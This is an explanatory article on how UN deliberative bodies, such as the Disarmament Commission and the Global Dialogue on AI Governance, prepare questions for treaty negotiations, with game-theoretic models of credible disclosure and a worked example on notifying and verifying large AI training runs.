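# Deliberative Bodies That Prepare Questions for International AI Treaty Negotiations

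## What a deliberative body is and where it stands in the making of a treaty

In international diplomacy, a deliberative body is a forum that discusses an issue and may recommend what governments should do about it, but has no authority to agree the text of a treaty. That authority belongs to a negotiating body, whose mandate is to agree the text of an instrument for states to adopt. A deliberative body affects a treaty only indirectly, by influencing what the negotiators take up and what evidence they start from. Governments have set up deliberative bodies on disarmament, outer space, international criminal law and, since 2025, artificial intelligence, where the main one is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

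Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, causes the most concern. The procedures available for dealing with it are much older than the technology and have mostly been used in disarmament and criminal law.

### The basic terms

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its name (Article 2), so a "convention" or a "protocol" can be a treaty. Diplomats also speak of a binding instrument, an agreement that creates obligations under international law for the states that join it. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith (Article 26), but a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34).

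Resolutions of the UN General Assembly carry moral and political weight but do not legally bind governments, according to *United Nations General Assembly*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Nearly every forum described below exists because of such a resolution.

A mandate is the written decision that sets a body's task, scope, membership, decision rule and end date. A negotiating mandate is a narrower decision, by a body with the authority to make it, to open talks on an instrument. It states the instrument's subject and sometimes its legal form. Delegates with a mandate to "consider" an issue can discuss treaty clauses at length without producing any treaty text.

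In UN practice, a decision passes by consensus when no delegation formally objects and none calls for a vote, according to UN lawyers' opinions collected in a note by the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2007). Consensus does not require unanimity, since a delegation can dislike a text, put its reservations on record and still let the decision through. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as an oral or written statement against adoption. In most UN bodies, any member can insist on a vote, and the body must then hold one. A few bodies have formally limited themselves to consensus, so a single objector can block a decision there. Consensus does not add to a decision's legal force, so a recommendation adopted this way is still a recommendation.

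### From a concern to a treaty in force

The usual path to a treaty has six stages. A government gets its concern onto the agenda of an international organisation, and experts or officials study it. A body with the authority to do so, often the General Assembly, then issues a negotiating mandate. Negotiators draft a text, a conference or assembly adopts it, and states ratify it one by one until it enters into force. Deliberative bodies do most of their work in the study stage, and their recommendations matter mainly when governments decide whether to issue a mandate and how to word it.

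Real cases are less orderly. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of an international criminal court* (1995) recounts how work on the International Criminal Court began with a text. In 1992 the Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to draft a statute for a court. The Commission finished in 1994 and recommended a conference to conclude a convention. The Assembly instead set up an ad hoc committee, open to all member states, to review the main issues in the draft. The committee found that states still disagreed on substance and advised that further discussion would work best alongside drafting. In December 1995 the Assembly therefore created a preparatory committee to do both.

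A year later, in the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of an international criminal court* (1996), member states acknowledged that major issues remained open but still set the conference for 1998. A later United Nations resolution cites the conference's Final Act, dated 17 July 1998. So a complete expert draft existed four years before the conference ended, when governments had yet to do most of their deliberating and had not agreed to the text.

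The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the act that fixes the form and content of a treaty's text. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty's substance. A state consents to be bound by a further act, commonly ratification. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join.

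The treaty then enters into force on the terms set out in its text or, if the text sets none, once all the negotiating states have consented. This last stage can take time. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. According to NTI's chronology, the treaty reached 50 ratifications on 25 September 2014 and entered into force on 24 December.

### The division of labour of 1978

The clearest official statement of the difference between deliberating and negotiating comes from the UN General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament. According to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, this was the first time since 1932 that virtually all countries had met to review arms control. On 30 June, the Assembly adopted the *Final Document of the Special Session of the General Assembly on Disarmament* (1978) without a vote.

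In paragraph 113 of that United Nations text, governments agreed that disarmament needed two kinds of bodies, deliberative and negotiating. All member states were to sit in the deliberative body, while the negotiating body was to stay fairly small "for the sake of convenience".

Paragraph 118 created the deliberative body, the Disarmament Commission, which considers disarmament problems, makes recommendations and reports to the Assembly every year. Paragraph 120 dealt with the negotiating body, then called the Committee on Disarmament. It was open to the nuclear-weapon states and 32 to 35 others, and 35 eventually joined the five nuclear powers. The Committee became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984 and now has 65 members, according to *Central components of the UN Disarmament Machinery*, a course page from EUNPDC, a European research consortium.

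Governments also gave the two bodies different decision rules. The Commission must make every effort to decide substantive issues by consensus "in so far as possible", but its rules of procedure allow votes. The Committee was to conduct its work by consensus. Governments thus applied the stricter rule to the body that would produce binding text, where a state has most to lose from being outvoted.

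The Commission sends its recommendations to the General Assembly, which passes them on to the Committee. The Committee adopts its own agenda, "taking into account" what the Assembly has recommended. It is not obliged to take up any recommendation, and because it works by consensus, any one member could keep an item off the agenda.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces the split to an earlier Disarmament Commission of 1952, whose mandate was to prepare proposals for a disarmament treaty. That Commission met only occasionally after 1959, and from 1960 governments negotiated in a succession of smaller committees, the first of which had ten members. In 1978 governments formalized a separation that already existed in practice, and gave every UN member a seat in the present Disarmament Commission, which does not draft treaties. The present Commission agreed on nothing of substance between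 1999 and 2017, but a 2024 UN report on its work confirms that paragraph 118 is still its mandate.

### Types of preparatory forum

Governments can prepare an issue in several other forums. The five main types differ in who takes part, what they may produce and who receives the result.

| Type | Who sits in it | What it may produce | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental expert group | A limited number of government experts; the UN Secretary-General appoints the group | A study, often with recommendations | The General Assembly, sometimes also a negotiating body |
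| Open-ended working group | Any member state that wishes to attend | Recommendations | The General Assembly |
| Preparatory committee | Usually all member states | Arrangements for a conference, and draft text if the mandate allows | The General Assembly, then the conference |
| Scientific panel | Scientists in a personal capacity | Assessments of evidence that do not prescribe policy | The organisation that created it |
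| Unofficial dialogue | Experts and former officials who do not represent governments | Papers and proposals without official standing | No one formally; participants may brief their governments |

NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)* describes the basic task of a governmental expert group as studying an issue and reporting its findings to the General Assembly. Membership can be limited. The UN's group on cyber security had 25 member states at one point and met in closed session, according to AMUN (2021), though this is a handbook for student UN simulations and not the strongest source.

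"Open-ended" in the name of a working group refers to membership, not duration. The current group on preventing an arms race in outer space has a mandate to submit recommendations on the subject "in all its aspects", according to a study guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025).

The UN's new AI panel is a fairly pure example of a scientific panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel presents one summary report a year at the Global Dialogue, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

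Diplomats call an unofficial dialogue Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a personal capacity. Participants in either kind do not speak for a government, so they cannot commit a government to anything.

The type of forum only roughly limits what a group does, because a mandate can take the group well towards drafting. In 2018 and 2019 an expert group was asked to recommend "substantial elements" of a binding instrument on an arms race in outer space, according to a UNODA list. The chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons had a mandate for a set of elements for an instrument, and he called the resulting running text his "best guess" in a published speech, the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

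Deliberative bodies also differ in who receives their reports. According to UNODA, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to send the report of an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament to both the Assembly and the Conference on Disarmament. This gave the group a direct channel to negotiators, which the Disarmament Commission does not have.

### Two borderline cases

The preparatory committee for the International Criminal Court is a borderline case of a deliberative body. Its 1995 mandate was to discuss the main issues further and "to draft texts", aiming for a consolidated convention that most states could accept. In a loose sense it only prepared the convention, since it could neither adopt it nor call the conference. The committee itself recognised that calling the conference was for the Assembly to decide.

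It is still better to count the preparatory committee as a negotiating body, because governments sat in it and bargained over the wording of an instrument that states would later adopt. This holds even though the Rome conference could reopen the wording, since drafting bodies often hand over unfinished text. When UNCITRAL could not reach consensus on parts of a draft convention in 1972, for example, it put the disputed provisions in square brackets and left them for a conference to settle. Deliberation on the criminal court therefore ended in December 1995, when the ad hoc committee that reviewed issues gave way to a preparatory committee that wrote text. A preparatory committee that deals only with a conference's agenda and rules would not count as a negotiating body.

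The Global Dialogue is puzzling for the opposite reason, since its mandate contains the word "agree". The second Dialogue is due to be held in New York in 2027. Under paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325, its Co-Chairs will hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance. The results are meant to inform further discussions and a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

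The United Nations draft of June 2025 provided for consultations on a resolution on AI governance. The draft of 17 July 2025 instead provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The final version, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in August, returned to consultations and dropped the declaration.

So the Dialogue is a deliberative body. States may agree on something in it, but the result will go to more discussion and will not be treaty text. Even the July wording would not have changed this, since a declaration does not ordinarily bind anyone. The consultations do require more of governments than the Dialogue's other product, a chair's summary, which a chair issues on personal authority and states have not agreed line by line. The first Dialogue, in 2026, ended with such a summary, in which the Co-Chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence",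 according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A state would find it somewhat harder to disown an understanding that its own diplomats accepted than to ignore a summary it never approved.

### Why frontier AI raises the matter now

Companies in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. According to the UN Innovation Network, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs noted in their 2026 summary that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The effects of AI are much less concentrated, because people abroad can use or misuse a model soon after its release. A government with no AI industry of its own therefore still has an interest in how foreign developers test and release their systems.

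As of October 2026, no global treaty appears to limit what those developers may build. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, has produced a convention on AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit capability. Resolution 79/325 does not bind governments and excludes military AI. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a future treaty would place no obligation on the United States or China if they did not join, however many other states ratified it.

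## What talk without commitment can achieve

A deliberative body can affect a treaty only indirectly, by changing what governments are willing to discuss, what they know or what they want. Scholars have described all three routes, but their accounts rest on different premises, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Getting to the table

Prenegotiation is the phase in which parties decide whether to negotiate, about what, with whom and in what format. Much of the early writing on it came out of Middle East diplomacy. Harold Saunders's *Pre-Negotiation Phase* (1984) traced the steps that led to the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and the obstacles that still blocked talks between Israelis and Palestinians. As an American official, Saunders had worked on the Arab-Israeli conflict, where the hard part had been to bring together parties who would not recognise or speak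 to one another. He wanted teaching and research to cover the stages before negotiation too.

Pre-negotiation has no standard definition. Wakelin's *Pre-Negotiations* quotes one from Saunders, in which the phase meets two needs: "the defining of the problem and developing a commitment to negotiation". For the political scientist William Zartman, it begins when one party considers negotiating and tells the others so, and it ends when they agree to formal talks or one of them drops the idea. Janice Gross Stein, who edited a 1989 volume on how parties come to negotiate, stressed that the parties have already narrowed the agenda and the list of participants by the time formal talks open.

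This account assumes that governments do not know in advance whether a negotiation would leave them better off, and that exploring the question is less damaging than opening formal talks and failing in public. It does not assume that anyone changes their mind on the substance. A government could enter the phase wanting loose limits on AI training and leave it wanting the same limits, but with reason to think a deal is possible.

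The account is hard to test, because almost any conversation before a treaty looks like prenegotiation in hindsight, and historians study failed treaties less. Saunders at least compared a blocked case with a successful one. But his cases were conflicts between a few enemies, where the lack of a settlement did obvious harm. Governments that disagree about frontier AI may feel no such pressure to talk.

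### What an interested party can credibly say

Suppose governments are already talking and one of them knows something the others need. Game theorists call its statements "cheap talk" if they cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

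In a simple version with AI, a developer state (one whose companies build frontier AI) knows the highest safe level of AI training on a scale from 0 to 1. The other governments know only that every value on the scale is equally likely. They will set the permitted level and want it to equal the highest safe level. The developer state wants it to be higher than that by a bias *b*, because its companies would profit. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the permitted level and the level it wants.

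Suppose *b* is 0.05. The developer state then cannot credibly report its exact level. If the others believed such reports, a state whose true level was 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly what it wanted. The others would expect this and subtract 0.05, and the developer state would then add more.

Vague reports can be credible. Suppose the developer state can say only "low", "medium" or "high", and everyone takes these words to mean 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. The other governments then do best to choose the middle of the reported range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A developer state with a true level of 0.10 wants them to choose 0.15. If it says "low", they choose 0.07, which is 0.08 less than it wants. If it says "medium", they choose 0.30, which is 0.15 more than it wants. It therefore tells the truth, because it would like to exaggerate a little but can only exaggerate a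 lot.

A developer state whose true level lies exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, and this condition determines the cuts. At 0.133, for example, the state wants 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. With these loss functions, the condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2, so the three ranges have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. A fourth range does not fit because, even if the lowest had almost no length, the four would need 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2 on a scale of length 1. In general, *N* ranges fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Two ranges therefore require *b* to be below 1/4. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the developer state can convey nothing, and the others choose 0.5 whatever it says.

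| Bias *b* | Most ranges it can signal | Where the cuts fall | Typical gap between permitted and safe level (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The table shows the best case for each bias. With a bias of 0.05, the parties could also settle into using two words with a cut at 0.40, or into a pattern where nobody listens and the developer state therefore has no reason to say anything informative. This last pattern is always an equilibrium, so a forum can be uninformative even when its members' interests are close enough for them to learn something from each other.

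The developer state also loses from vague reports. Before it learns the true level, its expected loss with three ranges is about 0.018. If the others could see the truth, its loss would be 0.0025, about a seventh as much. It would still not get the extra 0.05 it wants, but it would avoid the much larger errors that vague reports cause. A government with a moderate bias thus has its own reason to want a way to prove what it says.

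These results depend on several assumptions. One is the squared loss, which makes a limit that is too high exactly as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. If the true level is 0.50 and the developer state says "high", the others permit 0.73, well into the unsafe range. Governments that feared a catastrophe would choose a limit below the middle of the range, which would move the cuts.

The developer state also has to know the answer, and with frontier AI it may not. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a variant in which the sender must first acquire the information at a cost. Talk is also rarely costless. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) points out that people usually communicate through several channels and that misreporting is costly in some of them. It adds such a channel to the model and finds that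 the results approach those for pure cheap talk as the costs of misreporting shrink. Diplomats also meet repeatedly, so a government that others catch in a false statement may suffer for it later. The example also has only one sender, whereas two rival developer states could contradict each other in front of everyone else.

So the numbers are not estimates. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally, under further assumptions, that talk can be more informative when preferences are closer. This suggests that assurances about AI safety will carry the least weight between the governments that disagree most.

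### Claims that others can check

Cheap talk is one of two main branches of this theory. In the other, information is verifiable, so a party can withhold it but cannot lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second branch to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom.

That one change reverses the result. Take the same example with a bias of 1/4, at which assurances convey nothing, and let the developer state either prove its true level or stay silent. Suppose the others at first read silence as 0.5, the average of the whole scale. Any developer state with a true level above 0.5 then does better to publish its proof, and only those below 0.5 stay silent. But the average of those is 0.25, so the others should read silence as 0.25. Now every developer state above 0.25 publishes, and the average of the silent ones falls to 0.125. This continues until the others read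 silence as the worst value on the scale and every developer state with anything better to show has shown it. The result holds whatever the size of the bias and doesn't require the states to trust one another.

The argument works only if the others know that the evidence exists. If they think the developer state may never have run the test, they have an innocent explanation for its silence, and the process stops early. Governments would also offer commercial secrecy and national security as innocent explanations. Proof must also be easy to provide and must concern the fact that matters. Nobody can currently prove a "highest safe level" of training. A developer state could more plausibly prove narrower facts, such as how much computing power a training run used or how a model performed when outsiders repeated a given test. It would prefer to prove the flattering ones.

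A deliberative body could make a practical difference here by having delegates agree beforehand on which tests count. If it is also common knowledge which developers have run those tests, other governments can learn something from a government's refusal to show the results.

### Arguing and bargaining

The first two accounts take each government's ultimate goals as given, but the third does not. Thomas Risse's *Let's Argue!* (2000) presented arguing as a distinct mode of action in world politics, alongside pursuing fixed interests and following norms. The political theorist Jon Elster had earlier compared arguing with bargaining in constituent assemblies.

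Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, distinguish bargaining from arguing. In bargaining, parties exchange demands, threats and promises. Each party judges only whether the other's threats and promises are credible, and power comes from resources and the ability to walk away. If they reach a compromise, they still want what they wanted at the start. In arguing, parties claim that something is true or right, and they must appeal to an authority both sides accept, such as an earlier treaty, a scientific finding or a neutral audience. If an argument succeeds, at least one party changes what it wants, for reasons the parties share.

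A developer state that refuses to sign any treaty with inspections is bargaining. If it claims that inspections would make it easier to steal AI models, it is arguing, because the others can ask for evidence and propose safeguards. Delegates often do both at once. Ulbert and colleagues found that pure bargaining and pure arguing were rare, and that negotiators constantly justified their demands by appealing to norms or facts.

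Elster argued that public debate has a "civilizing effect". Speakers can rarely defend a plainly selfish position publicly, so they present it as serving the common good, and others can then challenge them on those terms. This works even on delegates who have no interest in the truth. Ulbert and colleagues argue that a delegate who only repeats the same lines may keep a veto but will hardly influence the text, so even a strategic government has to engage with others' arguments.

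For this account to hold, governments must share some standards to appeal to and be open to revising what they want. Delegates act on instructions, so those who are persuaded must also be able to convince their governments. Ulbert and colleagues call this "two-level arguing" and think it requires a democratic system with open public debate. If they are right, two-level arguing would be harder for China than for most other states that matter for frontier AI.

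### What researchers found in real negotiations

The project behind that report began with eight case studies, including the landmine ban, a convention on child labour, the review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the climate talks and the International Criminal Court. The researchers chose negotiations because diplomats have instructions to advance national interests, so if arguments matter there, they probably matter more widely in world politics.

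The researchers used process tracing, which means reconstructing events closely enough to see what caused what. Where they could, they compared texts by the same government before, during and after the talks, and they interviewed participants. They inferred persuasion if a result went against the will of the more powerful parties, if a government openly conceded a point and changed its position for no outside reason, or if governments that had begun with different justifications ended with the same one.

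The clearest examples involve new facts about causes. In the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, governments had long treated child labour as a consequence of poverty, which gave poor countries a reason to wait. The organisation's staff showed that child labour also prolongs poverty. Development then became a reason to act, and a convention became possible. In the landmine talks, a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that anti-personnel mines had only modest military value, far outweighed by the damage they did to the development of many societies. This weakened the security argument for keeping them.

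These cases may not be persuasion in the strong sense. A defence ministry that gives up mines because they turn out to be of little use still wants security as much as before and has only learned something about mines. The second account, on which talk passes information, explains this equally well. Ulbert and colleagues distinguish a weak effect of arguing, which changes knowledge, from a strong one, which changes interests and preferences, and their best cases fit the weak effect at least as well. This may be good news for a body preparing talks on AI, because governments can learn something new without changing their interests or preferences.

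Some expectations about arguing held up better than others. Arguments had more influence when speakers could point to agreed norms. At one nuclear review conference, a diplomat from a nuclear-weapon state lost a dispute after seeming to question the treaty's disarmament obligation. The speaker's credibility mattered a great deal, as did how well the argument fit what listeners already believed. Results were mixed on whether arguing works better in closed or open meetings.

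Uncertainty was neither necessary nor sufficient for persuading governments, although the researchers had expected it to make persuasion easier. It did lead governments to consult experts, sometimes to put off a decision. Also contrary to expectation, arguing mattered for more than technical rules. Talks on who pays or who cuts emissions first needed agreement on what was fair, and the lack of it blocked progress in the climate talks for years.

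The evidence is thin in places. Written records of the talks existed for only four of the eight cases, and many interviewees could not remember who had argued what. The researchers dropped the case on EU climate policy for lack of data, and they could not finish some of the others as planned because the funding ran out. They say they could hardly establish firm conclusions about when arguing works. *Deliberately Changing the Discourse* (Risse and Ulbert 2005) draws on studies from the same project for its account of the conditions, so it is not independent confirmation.

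### The International Criminal Court

The strongest case for persuasion is the criminal court that governments agreed on at Rome in 1998. Nicole Deitelhoff wrote the project's case study on it and later published *The Discursive Process of Legalization* (2009). She begins by asking why states agreed to the court when major powers, above all the United States, opposed the plans and states would give up a great deal of sovereignty for uncertain benefits. If states simply followed their interests and weak states gave way to strong ones, the court would not exist, or at least not with the powers it has.

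Deitelhoff attributes the outcome to persuasion during the talks. The "islands of persuasion" in her subtitle are settings where arguments can count for more than power, and on her account the court's supporters helped create them. According to the project report, there was no real precedent for such a court, so supporters had to reframe the issue until they could connect it to norms that governments already accepted. The report adds that the American delegation behaved inconsistently, lost the trust of other delegations and ended up isolated. Many observers thought this was one of the main reasons the conference adopted the statute against all expectations.

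If other states stopped listening to the United States because they no longer trusted it, its loss of credibility explains part of the outcome that the theory attributes to good arguments. This case was not among the four with written protocols, so it lacks the record needed to settle the matter. Persuasion also failed to win over the United States, the most powerful opponent. The conference adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with the United States voting against, and the United States has never ratified it. A court can function without its largest opponent, though with difficulty, but a treaty limiting frontier AI could hardly work without the United States or China.

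A further problem in applying this to deliberative bodies is that governments argued over much of the court's design in negotiating bodies, the preparatory committee and the Rome conference, and most of the project's other cases were also negotiations. Delegates may be freer to reconsider in a forum where nothing they say commits their government, but they may also drop a new view at the first meeting where expressing it would commit their government.

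The European Convention of 2002–2003 is closer to a preparatory forum, since it prepared a constitutional text for EU governments to negotiate afterwards. Kleine and Risse (2005), in *Arguing and Persuasion in the European Convention*, ask why it adopted a single text when the intergovernmental conferences at Amsterdam and Nice, which faced the same lasting divisions, had failed. Governments signed a treaty in 2004, but the agreement reached in the Convention did not extend to French and Dutch voters, who rejected the treaty in ratification referendums the following year.

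### Persuasion or strategy

Sceptics reply that governments use arguments as tools. Frank Schimmelfennig made this case in *The Community Trap* (2001), about the European Union's decision to admit countries from central and eastern Europe. Several member governments expected to lose money or influence if the Union expanded. Supporters of enlargement reminded them that the Union had promised for decades to be open to all European democracies. The reluctant governments could not break that promise without damaging their own standing, so they gave way, though on Schimmelfennig's account their preferences had not changed. He calls this method "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments that appeal to shared norms.

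His account predicts much of what the persuasion theorists observed, including that publicly stated reasons converge, weaker states win some disputes and existing norms favour whoever can cite them. Ulbert and colleagues partly agree with him, conceding that nobody can infer a speaker's motives from what the speaker says. The two camps disagree mainly about what goes on inside governments, where public records are least informative.

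A government's confidential instructions and internal memos would be better evidence than its speeches of whether it was persuaded to change its position or only pressured into it, because they are not written to impress an audience. If it was persuaded, these papers should give the same reasons as its speeches and change at about the same time. If it was only pressured, they should discuss the consequences of holding out. A persuaded government should also keep its position after the pressure ends, defend it at home, and apply the same reasoning to related questions that nobody has raised with it, while a pressured one should do the minimum and look for ways to back out. Interviews years later cannot show much of this, and foreign ministries usually keep the relevant papers closed for decades.

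Whether a government was persuaded or rhetorically pressured hardly matters for the adoption of a treaty, because a reluctant vote counts as much as a convinced one. It matters later, when the government has to ratify the treaty and then comply with it despite the burden. It also affects what a deliberative body should try to produce. Persuasion requires arguments and evidence that listeners find convincing, while rhetorical pressure requires a record of earlier promises, and few such promises exist on frontier AI. If a government has never endorsed any limit on what developers may build, others have no promise to hold it to.

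## Turning a concern about AI into a question negotiators can decide

Governments can agree that frontier AI is dangerous without getting closer to a treaty, because a treaty must state who has to do what, from when, and how others will check. To agree on one, they need a question they can settle by choosing between specific answers. A deliberative body has fully prepared such a question when it can give negotiators five things: agreed facts, working definitions, a limited set of options, a record of who objects to what and why, and a tested way to check compliance.

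Agreed facts are statements that governments with opposed interests all accept, each with its level of uncertainty. Working definitions fix what terms mean during the discussion and leave negotiators free to choose other words for the treaty. The set of options should be small enough for a ministry to work out the burdens each would place on it. A record of objections helps negotiators distinguish governments that doubt a fact, and might change their minds on better evidence, from those that dislike the result and may want something in return. A way to check compliance counts as tested only if people from several countries have tried it in conditions close to real use.

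None of this requires governments to want the same outcome, and the last two products are most useful when they don't.

### An example: notice of large training runs

Suppose the question is "Which AI training runs must be notified in advance?" In a training run, a developer's computers adjust a model, often for weeks or months, until it performs well. A duty to notify is a mild rule because it does not stop anyone from training a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats notification as an early step for national regulators, who could later demand a risk assessment before each run and eventually approve runs one by one. He notes that until recently, governments learned of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

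The question sounds simple but contains eight smaller ones, about scope, unit, threshold, timing, verification, confidentiality, updating and exit.

A rule's scope determines whose training runs it covers, and which parts of them. Developers usually build a model in two stages: pre-training on a huge body of data, then post-training, which improves it at particular tasks. A rule limited to pre-training would be the simplest. But Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), expect much of the danger to come from post-training and from the use of existing models. They call limits on large training runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. A draft treaty by Scher and other colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), therefore has a separate limit for post-training.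 Governments would also have to decide whether to cover military runs. If they excluded these, as they did in the UN's resolution on AI, any of them could avoid giving notice by classifying a run as military.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found that most count the floating-point operations, or elementary calculations on a chip, used in training. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and chips are physical objects that outsiders can count. The link to capability is only an observed pattern, though, so some researchers want to add other measures, each of which has its own problem. For example, there is no standard measure of data quality, and developers find it hard to predict a model's capabilities before they train it.

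Even a count of operations needs a working definition. Researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or to include post-training and later use, so two governments could both accept a threshold of "10²⁵ operations" and apply it to different training runs. Some proposals also set a threshold in operations per second, which applies to a facility rather than a run. Inspectors can apply this threshold before anyone switches the machines on.

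### How large is too large

The proposals differ most on how much computation a training run can use before it becomes illegal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which deal mainly with verification and set no figure. In the other four, the limit varies by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's proposal and that of Andrea Miotti and colleagues would both require a licence above 10²⁵ and prohibit runs above 10²⁷.

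Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs a twentieth of that size, while Aguirre would license runs many times larger. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties starting at 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports starting at 10²⁶. Earlier treaty proposals were often stricter. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The lowest was in a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil, so Miotti's threshold for regulation rose ten-thousandfold in about two years.

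Some of this disagreement is about aims. Someone who wants to stop AI from becoming more capable at all has reason to favor a very low limit, while someone who wants to leave the present industry mostly alone has reason to favor a high one. A deliberative body cannot settle this difference by finding facts, but it can record it so that negotiators do not mistake it for a technical dispute. It can also find out which dangerous capabilities have appeared at which sizes of training run, and how many developers each threshold would affect.

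A threshold for requiring notice can be lower than one for prohibition, because sending a notice takes little effort, but it can still be too low to be useful. Sixteen chips of the kind described below would perform 10²² operations in 18 days. A threshold at that level would require university laboratories to send notices, and officials would have trouble finding the few that matter.

### How early notice must come

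The length of a run follows from a simple division:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use)

Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If a developer gets 40% of the rated speed from 100,000 such chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% of the rated speed it would take 39 days, and at 50%, 23 days. The table gives the result for other sizes at 40%.

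| Operations in the run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days |

If the rule allowed developers to report within 30 days of starting, the notice for a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips could arrive after the run had ended. The million-chip column is also plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre could hold about a million and finish the same run in three days. Governments that want to ask questions before a model exists therefore need notice far enough ahead of the run to read it and respond before the run begins.

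Developers should be able to give long notice, since Belfield points out that a frontier run follows a lot of planning and internal checks. Notice is harder when a developer plans a run just below the threshold and then decides to continue past it. The rule could require the developer to pause at the threshold and give notice, or it could apply to any run that might plausibly cross the threshold. Pausing would interrupt expensive work, while the broader rule would require notice for more runs that never cross the threshold.

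### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Inspectors would have to check the runs that governments declare and find any undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider checking declared runs technically manageable. Inspectors could visit data centres, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to see whether the results match. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors.

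Finding hidden facilities is harder, especially small ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the cut-off is thin. It comes from one open-source analysis, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. The estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

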